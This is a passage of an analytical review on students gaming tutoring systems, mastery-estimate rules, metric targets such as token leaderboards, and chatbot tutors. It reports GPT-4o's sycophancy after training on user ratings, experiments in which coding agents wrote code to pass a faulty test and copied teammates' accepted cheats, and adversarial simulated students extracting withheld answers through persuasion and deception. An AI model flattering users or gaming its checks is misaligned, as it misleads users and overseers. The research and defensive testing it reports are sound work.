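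The learning term is the same whether the student thought about the step or clicked through it. Nearly three-quarters of that 0.19 comes from assuming the student may have learned something after the error. This assumption may overestimate learning for a student who went straight to the bottom-out hint and copied it.

### Reaching mastery by luck

A guess value of 0.20 is too low for a menu with two options, where a student guessing at random is right half the time. That student has a one-in-eight chance of getting the first three questions right and reaching 0.99.

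The student can also keep trying. With these values, three correct first attempts in a row take the estimate past 0.95 from any starting point. A random guesser therefore has at least a 51% chance of passing within ten two-option questions, and at least 86% within 25. The chance is lower in a topic with several skills, because the student has to pass all of them.

If the guess value were set to 0.50 for these menus, the student would need five right answers in a row from the start. The chance of guessing all five is one in 32. But designers often restrict the guess and slip values, because very high ones can make the model treat errors as signs of knowledge. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an online lesson on the method, Corbett and Anderson originally required a guess value below 0.3. Even at 0.3, three right answers would raise the model's estimate for this student from 0.30 to 0.96.

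The lesson also describes a 2008 version by Baker, Corbett and Aleven, in which the guess and slip values depend on the action as well as the skill. To train it, the researchers checked what each student did next, since a right answer followed by two errors was probably a guess. The trained model can judge a new answer without seeing later ones. Lucky guesses should therefore count for less. But if the model relies on speed, a guesser can get more credit by waiting a few seconds.

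### What a hint costs

MATHia's designers have changed how hints affect the estimate. The table applies the rules that Levin and colleagues describe for 2005 and 2021 to a student whose estimate is 0.30 at the start of a step.

| What the student does | Estimate under the 2005 rule | Estimate under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer at once | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reads the first hint, then answers correctly | 0.19 | 0.71 |
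| Reads a middle hint, then answers correctly | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Opens the bottom-out hint, then copies the answer | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Enters a wrong answer, then the right one | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Hint abuse lowers the estimate under both rules, so the tutor sets more problems. If a student copies the bottom-out hint on every step, the estimate will stay at about 0.17 and the student will never master the skill. When the student reaches the maximum number of problems, MATHia moves them on anyway. They will get full credit if the school counts finished topics, but none if it counts mastered skills.

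The 2021 rule penalizes students less for using hints sensibly. A student at 0.93 who is unsure of a step would fall to 0.68 after a wrong answer, but can now read a middle hint, answer correctly and stay at 0.93. The rule also removes the penalty for the first hint, which does little harm because that hint only restates the goal.

If a tutor scored the last answer on each step instead of the first, every row in the table would show 0.71. Gaming would then raise the estimate as much as knowing the answer would. So gaming can raise or lower a mastery estimate, depending on the scoring rule.

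### Simulated gaming in real logs

Gaming can also affect the estimates for students who don't game. MATHia's designers used to set the four values mostly by expert judgement, but Levin and colleagues report that the designers now often estimate them from student data, which includes gamers' answers. To test how much damage such data might do, Liu and colleagues added artificial gaming to two sets of logs, one from 1,709 ASSISTments students and the other from the 59 algebra students whose clips researchers had used to build gaming detectors.

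They trained three kinds of model on the altered logs: Bayesian knowledge tracing; the additive factors model, a regression that accounts for how often a student has practised a skill; and deep knowledge tracing, a neural network that learns from the whole sequence of answers. They altered 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data, then measured how well each model predicted whether a student's next answer would be right in unaltered data.

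| Added behaviour | What the researchers put in the logs | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Right answers changed to wrong ones, each after one second | −15.2% |
| Hint abuse | Three to five rapid hint requests, often followed by a right answer | −1.8% (ASSISTments only) |
| Systematic guessing | Quick wrong answers followed by a right one | About 0 |

In the worst case the researchers highlight, random errors reduced the additive factors model's AUC on the algebra logs by 28%. A drop that size would take a model from an AUC of 0.75, for example, to 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

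But the random errors are also the least realistic imitation of gaming, because guessers are sometimes right and gaming usually ends with the right answer. Changing large numbers of right answers to wrong ones mainly shows that models perform worse when much of their data is false. The two patterns that look more like gaming did far less damage.

Real gaming could still distort mastery estimates without much change in AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks its predictions. If gaming raised every student's estimate by a similar amount, the ranking might hardly change while many more students passed 0.95. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on mastery estimates to future work. They warn that students who abuse hints may appear to have mastered a skill, but under MATHia's rules these students would usually appear to know too little.

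They also left hint abuse out of the algebra tests, writing that the tutor had no hint function. But gaming detectors built on the same students' logs use hint requests as evidence, so the researchers may have had a copy of the data without those records.

### Predicting a state test

An outside test can show whether a tutor's measures are wrong, though not necessarily why. *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge* (Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, 2005) compared ASSISTments results with Massachusetts state mathematics test scores for 68 students. It predicted each student's test score by multiplying the share of questions they answered correctly on the first try by 54, the maximum score. The predictions correlated well with the real scores (0.7) but were 9 points too low on average.

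The researchers suspected gaming, because a student who guesses carelessly in the tutor may try harder in an exam that counts towards graduation. They calculated eight measures of possible gaming, such as making quick repeated attempts and reaching the bottom-out hint without making an attempt. None of them significantly explained the errors, and four of the eight correlations went in the opposite direction to the one expected, about as many as we would expect if the measures were unrelated to the errors.

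The study was too small to rule gaming out. Students had used the tutor for an average of 40 minutes and answered about ten test questions, so one more lucky answer would raise a typical student's prediction by about 5 points. With predictions this noisy, students with low ones would tend to score higher than predicted on the real test even if nobody gamed. Feng and colleagues found this pattern. The state test also gave partial credit on essay questions, which their simple formula ignored.

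Some of the teachers were already calling students over to show them logs of hints they hadn't read. The teachers also asked for a column in the grade report that would score how seriously each student was working. That score could help a teacher decide whom to talk to, but if it counted towards a grade, students would have a reason to find out what raised it.

### Minutes, lessons and points

Different targets reward different behaviour. Suppose the three students in the invented logs, who spent 48, 6 and 10 seconds on the first step, each continued at their own pace for half an hour.

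| Student | Minutes | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Works on each step | 30 | 37 |
| Abuses hints | 30 | 300 |
| Guesses systematically | 30 | 180 |

If a school sets a weekly target for minutes, these students get equal credit, and so would a student who left the program open and did nothing. Gaming brings no advantage under that target. But if the target is steps or lessons completed, the hint abuser finishes a week's work much faster. In a language app that awards the same points for every lesson, the quickest way to collect points would be to repeat the easiest one.

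A completion count can still be useful when no reward or penalty depends on it. In the study that followed ASSISTments students to college, those who had done more work in the software were more likely to enrol. If a school turned that count into a quota, some students could meet it by gaming, and the count would probably predict enrolment less well.

Not every student would respond this way, since students' own wish to get through many problems was only weakly linked to gaming in the ASSISTments questionnaire. But a teacher's quota or a public ranking may pressure them more.

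### Employees who inflated their AI use

In 2026, several technology companies encouraged employees to use more AI, and some ranked them by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. When employees deliberately raised their token count, people called it "tokenmaxxing".

A number can apparently become a target without any official reward. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the *Financial Times* that some colleagues were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an internal tool for building AI agents, to raise their AI usage totals. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told staff the totals would not count in performance reviews, but several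 employees thought managers were watching the totals anyway.

Amazon later shut the leaderboard down, saying it had succeeded in getting people to use AI. 404 Media reported that some employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. A few admitted to cheating, including one whose managers had complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Amazon's explanation and the employees' could both be true, since a ranking can increase real use as well as wasteful use.

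A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" for about 85,000 workers. Roytburg reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million tokens (over 500 million words) per worker. That is far more than anyone could read in a month, so only software must have processed most of the text. Some of this processing may have been valuable, as when an agent searches a large body of code, but the total would count an agent's pointless overnight work in the same way.

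Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy use by saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if that is accurate, other engineers wouldn't necessarily become more productive by spending more, because an excellent engineer may have more good uses for the tools. Roytburg cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

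The reporting relies heavily on unnamed employees. It is good evidence that some people inflated their counts, but it doesn't show how many did or what share of the tokens they wasted.

The companies had one advantage over schools because every wasted token appeared on a bill. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) cites a Bain consultant who said that large businesses' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In June, Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use. A student who clicks through hints doesn't create an expense like this, so a school may never notice.

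### A model that pleased its users too much

Approval can also rise while the help gets worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days it decided to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

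OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this addition and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

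OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the mistake. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because the evaluation and trial results were good.

This resembles a tutor that relies on its own progress bars. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal, whether users liked the replies, so it was unlikely to show that they liked them for bad reasons. The testers could notice the problem because they judged the replies differently.

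OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain than its account of the release. The company called the explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings. The release combined several changes, and OpenAI thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to block a release based on people's judgement even when the figures look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help, since some people will regret advice they liked at first. But a student who passed a course with a chatbot's solutions might stay satisfied for years without having learned the material.

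### When a score for good teaching is the target

Developers of chatbot tutors can ask experts to define good teaching, then score the model against that definition instead of relying on students' approval. That score may still not predict learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on these tutors, concludes that they can improve learning, but that fluent dialogue and high scores for teaching quality aren't enough to show that they do. It also warns that a reward may train a model towards the wrong goal.

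*The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports a case where optimizing a language model for a teaching measure made its tutoring worse. Before that training, the researchers scored a model's decisions in 2,000 scenarios on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was 0.29, and almost no scenario scored below zero.

Part of that score came from the way the scale worked. For decisions about how to approach the subject, the model scored 0.37, but random choices would have scored about 0.25. For decisions about how to support the learner, it was only 0.04 better than random. Anyone who used the raw scores to decide what to improve could easily have picked the wrong part of the tutor.

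How much help a reply gives is another plausible measure of teaching. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used a five-level scale to classify 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students in a university course on AI. More than 95% of the replies fell into two categories, explaining and solving. The level of help added little to predictions of three later exam results once the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and students' behavior in the conversations.

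This is only weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter. If almost every student gets a lot of help, we can't learn much from the data about what would happen with less. But it does suggest that developers shouldn't assume a model that scores better on this scale will produce better exam results.

### AI agents that pass a faulty test

AI agents can also pass a check without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents.

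The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. An agent could also break its instructions by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

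The 7% depended on the instructions. When Vaid told single agents, in one sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated (44%), although they had seen no one else do so. In a later experiment with the same model, seeing one accepted cheat by a teammate raised the rate from 44% to 96%. In two other models, the rate rose from 9% to 86% and from 17% to 58%.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

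An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these mostly rejected cheats still cheated. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, but they can still learn from a rejected one how to pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked better than rejection, and in one experiment it cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

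This resembles gaming because in both cases a check accepts the right output without testing how anyone produced it, and others can pick up the trick. In classrooms, observers saw students teaching each other to game. Vaid's evidence on how tricks spread is much stronger, because he could change what an agent saw and keep everything else the same, while the classroom observers only reported what they happened to notice.

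But the agents broke an explicit rule, so their behavior was closer to cheating than to gaming. They also had no honest way to pass, whereas a student stuck on 65 = 10(x + 6) can learn to do the step. A fairer comparison would be a tutor whose answer key mistakenly rejects 60 and accepts only 16. Some students would report the error, but we would hardly call the others lazy for typing 16 to get to the next problem.

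The habit also seems less durable in agents than in students. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39% and 32%. A student who games the tutor this week, however, still knows its loopholes in next week's lesson.

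The harm differs too. An agent that cheated in these experiments did not lose a chance to learn, as a student can, because the model it ran on did not change. The damage was a program that didn't work. In a tutoring system, the 60 in the blank matters only as a sign that the student can multiply out a bracket.

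## Learners and chatbot tutors: dialogue logs, trials and attack tests

A chatbot tutor's log contains everything the student typed, so a researcher can often see a student ask outright for the answer. These logs show how students use a chatbot in a real course, but they don't measure what students learn. Trials can measure learning, though usually over a short period. In attack tests, software plays a student who wants the answer. These tests show how a tutor can fail, but not how often it fails with real students.

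### Six measures of a conversation

Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations between university students and chatbots in four courses. Four hundred of the conversations came from three courses where students could choose to use one of four guided tools, which were meant to ask questions and give hints. The other 100 came from StudyChat, a collection of chats from a computer science course whose teachers encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

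The researchers scored the conversations on six measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Conversational engagement | Number of turns (40%), follow-ups to the chatbot's replies (25%), references to earlier points (20%) and acknowledgements such as "I see" (15%) |
| Learning orientation | How far the student's messages explore ideas instead of seeking a solution |
| Scaffolding resistance | How often the student rejects or ignores a hint or guiding question |
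| Assignment dependency | Signs that the student is putting homework questions to the chatbot |
| Crisis mode | Changes in a student's busiest period, such as urgent language, blunter requests and late-night use |
| Usage concentration | How far use of the tool bunches into a few days of the semester |

Scaffolding resistance is the number of demands for the answer plus half the number of ignored hints, divided by the number of hints offered. If the tutor offers ten hints and the student demands the answer after two and ignores three, the score is (2 + 0.5 × 3) / 10, or 0.35. A language model judged most of the messages. The researchers based the weights on their teaching experience because they had no data on learning to fit them to.

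### Mostly requests for answers

The model classed 92% of the StudyChat conversations as answer-seeking and only 2% as exploratory. With the guided tools, the figures were 66.5% and 15.5%. Students describe their own use more favourably. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54% of college students in science and engineering reported using AI to support their own reasoning and 46% reported using it as a shortcut to answers. The survey figures aren't directly comparable with the model's because they are percentages of students, not conversations.

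Students who seek answers aren't always trying to avoid thinking. One of the guided tools gave medical students practice with past exam questions, and it had the lowest learning orientation of all (0.13). Kobler and colleagues accept that these students were using it properly, to test themselves. The 66.5% figure therefore probably overstates how often students using the guided tools were trying to avoid thinking.

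The paper's abstract also reports that students asked for solutions to assignment questions, copied word for word, when the chatbot was built into coursework. But the human raters gave 81% of the conversations they read the lowest possible rating for assignment dependency, and the researchers conclude in the results that students rarely paste in assignment text and usually put the question in their own words.

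A school that judged these chatbots by engagement would have learned little about any of this. StudyChat scored slightly higher for conversation than the guided tools (0.71 against 0.69), although its students explored ideas far less. Satisfaction ratings were no better a guide, since the correlation between students' satisfaction and their learning orientation was −0.02 in 100 dialogues from a separate dataset.

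Students resisted hints about equally on both kinds of platform, with resistance scores of 0.23 and 0.22. Kobler and colleagues also write that students ignored guidance 49% of the time, reworded their question to avoid it 21% of the time and asked directly for the answer 18% of the time. These percentages probably describe only the cases in which students avoided guidance, because the resistance scores would be above 0.5 if the percentages were shares of all guidance. They therefore don't show that students rejected most of the help.

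### Deployment or design

Students used the guided tools mainly around exams, with between 41% and 60% of a semester's use falling in a single week. They used StudyChat's assistant fairly evenly over the semester. The researchers conclude that how a course deploys a chatbot is a better predictor of how students use it than students' preferences or the system's design.

The data can't support that ranking. The only course that built the chatbot into its weekly assignments was also the only one with an unrestricted chatbot, so either difference could explain the results. The researchers also didn't ask students what they preferred. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that deployment, design and their interaction are together the strongest predictors.

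Some evidence suggests that a tool's design also affects resistance. The same biochemistry students used two guided tools in turn. The tool for the first half of the course gave answers when students pressed for them, while the tool for the second half kept asking guiding questions until students showed that they understood. Resistance was 0.16 with the flexible tool and 0.33 with the strict one. Students were probably more tired and more worried about exams in the second half, so the strict tool's design may explain only part of the increase.

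### Whether these measures detect gaming

Kobler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had built measures to detect such behaviour at scale before. To check their measures, one author rated 248 conversations and another rated 100 of those. The two raters' weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was between 0.58 and 0.67. When GPT-5 judged one turn at a time, its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 for learning orientation, 0.67 for scaffolding resistance and 0.59 for engagement. When it read the whole conversation at once, all three correlations fell below 0.5.

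These results are encouraging, but a correlation is an easier test to pass than kappa, because a model that rated every conversation too high by the same amount could still get a correlation of 1. Assignment dependency failed the check. For the medical practice tool, the automatic method flagged 72% of conversations and the human raters flagged 7%.

Researchers have a partly validated way to recognise requests for answers in open conversation, but it is not yet a validated gaming detector. Both raters co-wrote the paper, and nobody has checked whether the students with the worst scores learn less. The same test exposed the trouble with menu problems in the algebra tutor. The measures also can't show why a student asked, because a student who requests the solution after half an hour of honest work types much the same sentence as one who hasn't tried.

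### A button that turns off the guardrails

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied 885 students in a first programming course at an Australasian university in 2024. The students worked on three short tasks with a chatbot that explained things but would not write code. Once they had started a chat, they could turn off these restrictions (the guardrails) with a "See Solution" button, which teachers told them they were welcome to use.

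Half the students never used it, 18% used it on one task, 18% on two and 14% on all three. Students who used it on every task averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, while the other groups averaged 72 or 73, so occasional use had no visible link with exam results. The researchers recognise that the lower average among students who used it every time may only mean that weak students needed the solutions more.

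Weak students also worked later. In the bottom quarter of the class, 52% of solution requests came on the last day, compared with 8% in the top quarter. But students who started late were no more likely than most others to request a solution, even though many gave time pressure as their reason.

Students' other reasons included being stuck, curiosity and a lack of self-control (one wrote, "I honestly just got lazy"). Some opened the solution only after finishing, to compare it with their own. Others worked backwards from it, much as some tutor users may treat the bottom-out hint as a worked example. Counting button presses would not distinguish between any of these students.

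The 50% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. The model behind the button received the problem text, but the restricted chatbot did not, so students had to explain the problem to it. The instructions for one task told students to begin by asking the chatbot to write the function. The three tasks together counted for only 0.1% of the course grade, and use varied from 17% on one task to 39% on another.

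### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a randomized trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI. According to an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three school grades.

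Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* gives the results, all relative to the control group.

| Group | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the plain-chatbot group would have averaged 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the hint-giving group 68 and 30. A school that saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a success.

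The hint-giving version largely removed the harm of the plain one, and students more than doubled their practice scores with it. Their exam results were still no better than those of students without a chatbot, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) also stresses.

This is stronger evidence that easy answers reduce learning than the correlations from older tutor logs, because students didn't choose which chatbot they got. But it doesn't isolate the effect of easy answers, because the hint-giving version had teachers' input as well as a rule against giving solutions, and either could have protected students. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied wrong answers from the plain chatbot, so its mistakes may account for part of the gap in practice scores. A current model would make fewer mistakes in school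 mathematics, which might raise practice scores without making students think more.

Students also misjudged how much they had learned, according to PsyPost, which is a problem for any company that evaluates a tutor by asking its users.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites a university physics trial in which students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. The trial measured immediate gains.

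### Trials from 2026

In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a programming assistant, none of which would give complete solutions. Two gave brief explanations, and two replied only with questions. In each pair, one version had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other had access only to the chat.

Of the 132 students in the analysis, 128 completed all three tasks. But when the researchers asked students to identify and explain a bug they had just fixed, only 57% of those who answered could do so fully. The figures were 67% and 61% for the two assistants that explained, and 48% and 50% for the two that only asked questions. Combined, they were roughly 64% and 49%, a difference that could still be due to chance. The trial had no group without AI and no later test, and the researchers left out students who hadn't used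 the assistant, so we can't tell from it whether any version helped.

Twenty students (15%) admitted to using another chatbot during the tasks, most often because they found the guidance inadequate. The share was highest (7 of 30) among students whose assistant could see everything but only asked questions. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, but researchers should look for this kind of switching. If students leave a strict tutor for an unrestricted one, the strict tutor's log will show fewer attempts to extract answers.

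Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much longer trial in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All 770 students in the analysis had the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half received practice problems in a fixed order, and the other half received problems whose difficulty was chosen by an algorithm. The students with algorithm-chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without digital devices (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28).

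Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial doesn't test its effect. The trial suggests that a tutor can reduce answer-seeking without blocking anything. A language model scored each student's chats from 1 to 10, with low scores for answer-seeking and high scores for asking for explanations or working through errors. The group with adaptive problems scored higher. The paper's main text doesn't compare these scores with human ratings, and the groups were talking about different problems, which may explain some of the difference.

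Students in the adaptive group also spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, but completed about the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain, though they warn that the link may not be causal. Time and attempts may be better signs of learning here than in many systems, because the platform disabled copying and pasting and the chatbot withheld answers.

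### Software that presses for the answer

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested tutors on 240 mathematics word problems. Each tutor had the solution and instructions not to reveal it. A language model played the student and tried to extract the solution through demands, emotional pressure, deception and persuasion. Persuasion worked best. With messages the researchers had written in advance, tutors leaked the answer in 66% to 74% of conversations under the three persuasive approaches, compared with 47% under emotional pressure.

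The researchers used two simulated students, one that only had instructions to attack and one they had trained on examples of attacks. They also tried two defences. In one, the tutor planned its teaching before replying. In the other, a second model checked each reply for the answer and a third rewrote it if necessary. The table gives the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer.

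| Tutor | Simple student | Trained student | Trained student, tutor plans first | Trained student, replies checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 10% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen 32B | 4% | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen 7B | 14% | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| TutorRL 7B | 17% | 83% | not reported | not reported |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 70% | not reported | not reported |
| MathDial-SFT | 40% | 70% | not reported | not reported |

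Developers had trained the last three models specifically for teaching, but this gave them no clear protection. TutorRL took longer to leak than the ordinary Qwen 7B but leaked about as often in the end. Both defences worked well on the two more robust models and much less well on the smallest Qwen.

These figures don't measure the risk from a school's own students. The simple simulated student often strayed from its task and solved the problem itself, which ended 75% of its conversations with Qwen 32B. The tutor's 4% leak rate is low partly because few of the attacks lasted long. In the other conversations, the rate was about 16%.

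The trained student probably errs in the other direction, because it never tires or becomes interested in the problem. When Qwen 32B leaked the answer, it did so after an average of 11 turns. A real student would have little reason to argue that long when they could switch to another chatbot. But classroom observers have seen students tell each other what works, so one persistent student could teach a whole class how to get the answer.

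The results also depend on which tutors were tested. All those in the table are fairly small open models. GPT-5 withheld answers far more reliably, although some of its hints revealed nearly the whole answer. The leakage rate counts only complete answers, and Zhao and colleagues did not assess the quality of the help, so a tutor that refused to discuss mathematics at all would have had a perfect score.

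### Harm over a longer conversation

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for a wider range of tutoring problems, from misleading explanations to discouraging students from checking their own work. The tests used 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

In their tests, "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% with single questions to 77.8% in conversations. This category covers excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment, rather than answer leakage. Across all 11 categories, average harm rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. The researchers wrote the longer conversations to escalate towards a particular harm, so the increase reflects harder tests as well as longer ones.

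They also measured how often the models gave away answers to single questions. Even the more careful models did so 14% to 16% of the time, and the largest Qwen model did so in 38% of its chemistry replies. The researchers had designed these questions, too, to invite bad tutoring, so ordinary students might see lower rates.

### Checking each reply before the student sees it

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses that uses software checks as well as instructions to the chatbot to limit help. It has eight levels of help, from encouragement to a full solution. Before each reply, ordinary software sets the highest level allowed based on the student's record, not their messages, so students can't raise the limit by arguing. Another program removes solution code from the reply. In risky situations, a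 second language model compares the draft with the limit and can send it back for revision.

In the first test, the checking model flagged 43% of replies to honest requests for help as needing revision, and about 77% of replies stayed within the limit. Pisan recorded the reason for each failure and corrected the causes. In one case, the tutor had given no code but had told the student in words exactly which symbol to change. By the final run, no reply to an honest request needed revision and every reply stayed within the limit.

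That result comes from about two dozen scripted turns, without real students or any measure of learning. Even if the turns had been a random sample, a tutor that broke the limit 12% of the time could have passed. The turns were also much the same as those used to guide the corrections, so new turns would be a harder test.

Students might get more help by answering badly on purpose, because the design sets a higher limit on help for those with low mastery. They would still need the instructor's permission to get a full solution. The live tests couldn't reveal this loophole because the simulated students in them had already mastered everything.

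Human tutors can also check an AI model's drafts before students see them, as they did in a UK classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The tutors approved the vast majority without edits. This suggests that the model usually behaved acceptably with ordinary pupils, though a busy tutor might also approve a draft that gave away slightly too much.

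### When another AI does the coursework

Pisan concedes that a determined student can retype the problem into another chatbot. No check on the course's own tutor can prevent that. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study, had already warned that take-home assignments and most online courses were vulnerable because nobody supervises the work.

Bhushan, Thomas and colleagues, in *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance*, trained GPT-4o to recognise AI-written short answers in online lessons. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for GPTZero, a commercial detector. That isn't accurate enough to justify accusing a learner of using AI. If 10% of answers came from AI and the detector classified 80% of both AI and human answers correctly, fewer than a third of the answers it flagged would be AI-written.

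Learners suspected of using AI during the lesson were more than twice as likely as others to correctly answer the matching question on the post-test. Bhushan and colleagues suspect that these learners also used AI on the test, so the result may not mean that copying from a chatbot helps people learn.

Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Some suspects may have been strong students whose polished answers looked machine-written and who would have done well on the test anyway. The researchers also suggest treating unusually high scores on related tasks as a sign of AI use. A detector that relied on such scores could not provide independent evidence about how AI use affects scores.

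An AI agent, a language model that operates other software, could open the lesson, complete each step and take the quiz for the student. The features that gaming detectors use would then describe the agent's behavior rather than the student's.

| Feature in the log | What it normally suggests | If the student copies from a chatbot | If an agent does the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a step | A very fast answer may be a guess | Time spent switching windows and typing | How fast the agent works |
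| Errors | A run of errors suggests guessing or struggle | The chatbot's errors and typing slips | The agent's errors |
| Hint requests | A quick run suggests hint abuse | The student has no need of hints | The agent may have no need of hints |
| Mastery estimate | What the student knows | Mostly what the chatbot knows | What the agent knows |

Suppose a student pastes 65 = 10(x + 6) into an outside chatbot and, half a minute later, copies 60 from the reply into the blank. The log would contain one correct first attempt at a normal speed, as it would for a student who multiplied out the bracket. None of the expert's patterns would match, because each includes a wrong answer.

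Copying answers from outside the tutor also has the opposite effect on the mastery estimate from hint abuse. A student who copies every bottom-out hint stays near 0.17 in the earlier example, but three answers copied from outside would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.99. The tutor would then move the student on without the practice that a low estimate would have triggered.

These conclusions follow from how the features work, and researchers still need to test them on logs where they know who had outside help. They would need a supervised test, like the exams without AI in the Taipei trial and the study by Bastani and colleagues. A school can also compare mastery estimates with supervised test results on a small scale. If a student has a mastery estimate of 0.99 for multiplying out brackets but can't do it on paper, they may have forgotten the skill, frozen in the test or never done the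 work, and a teacher would have to find out which.
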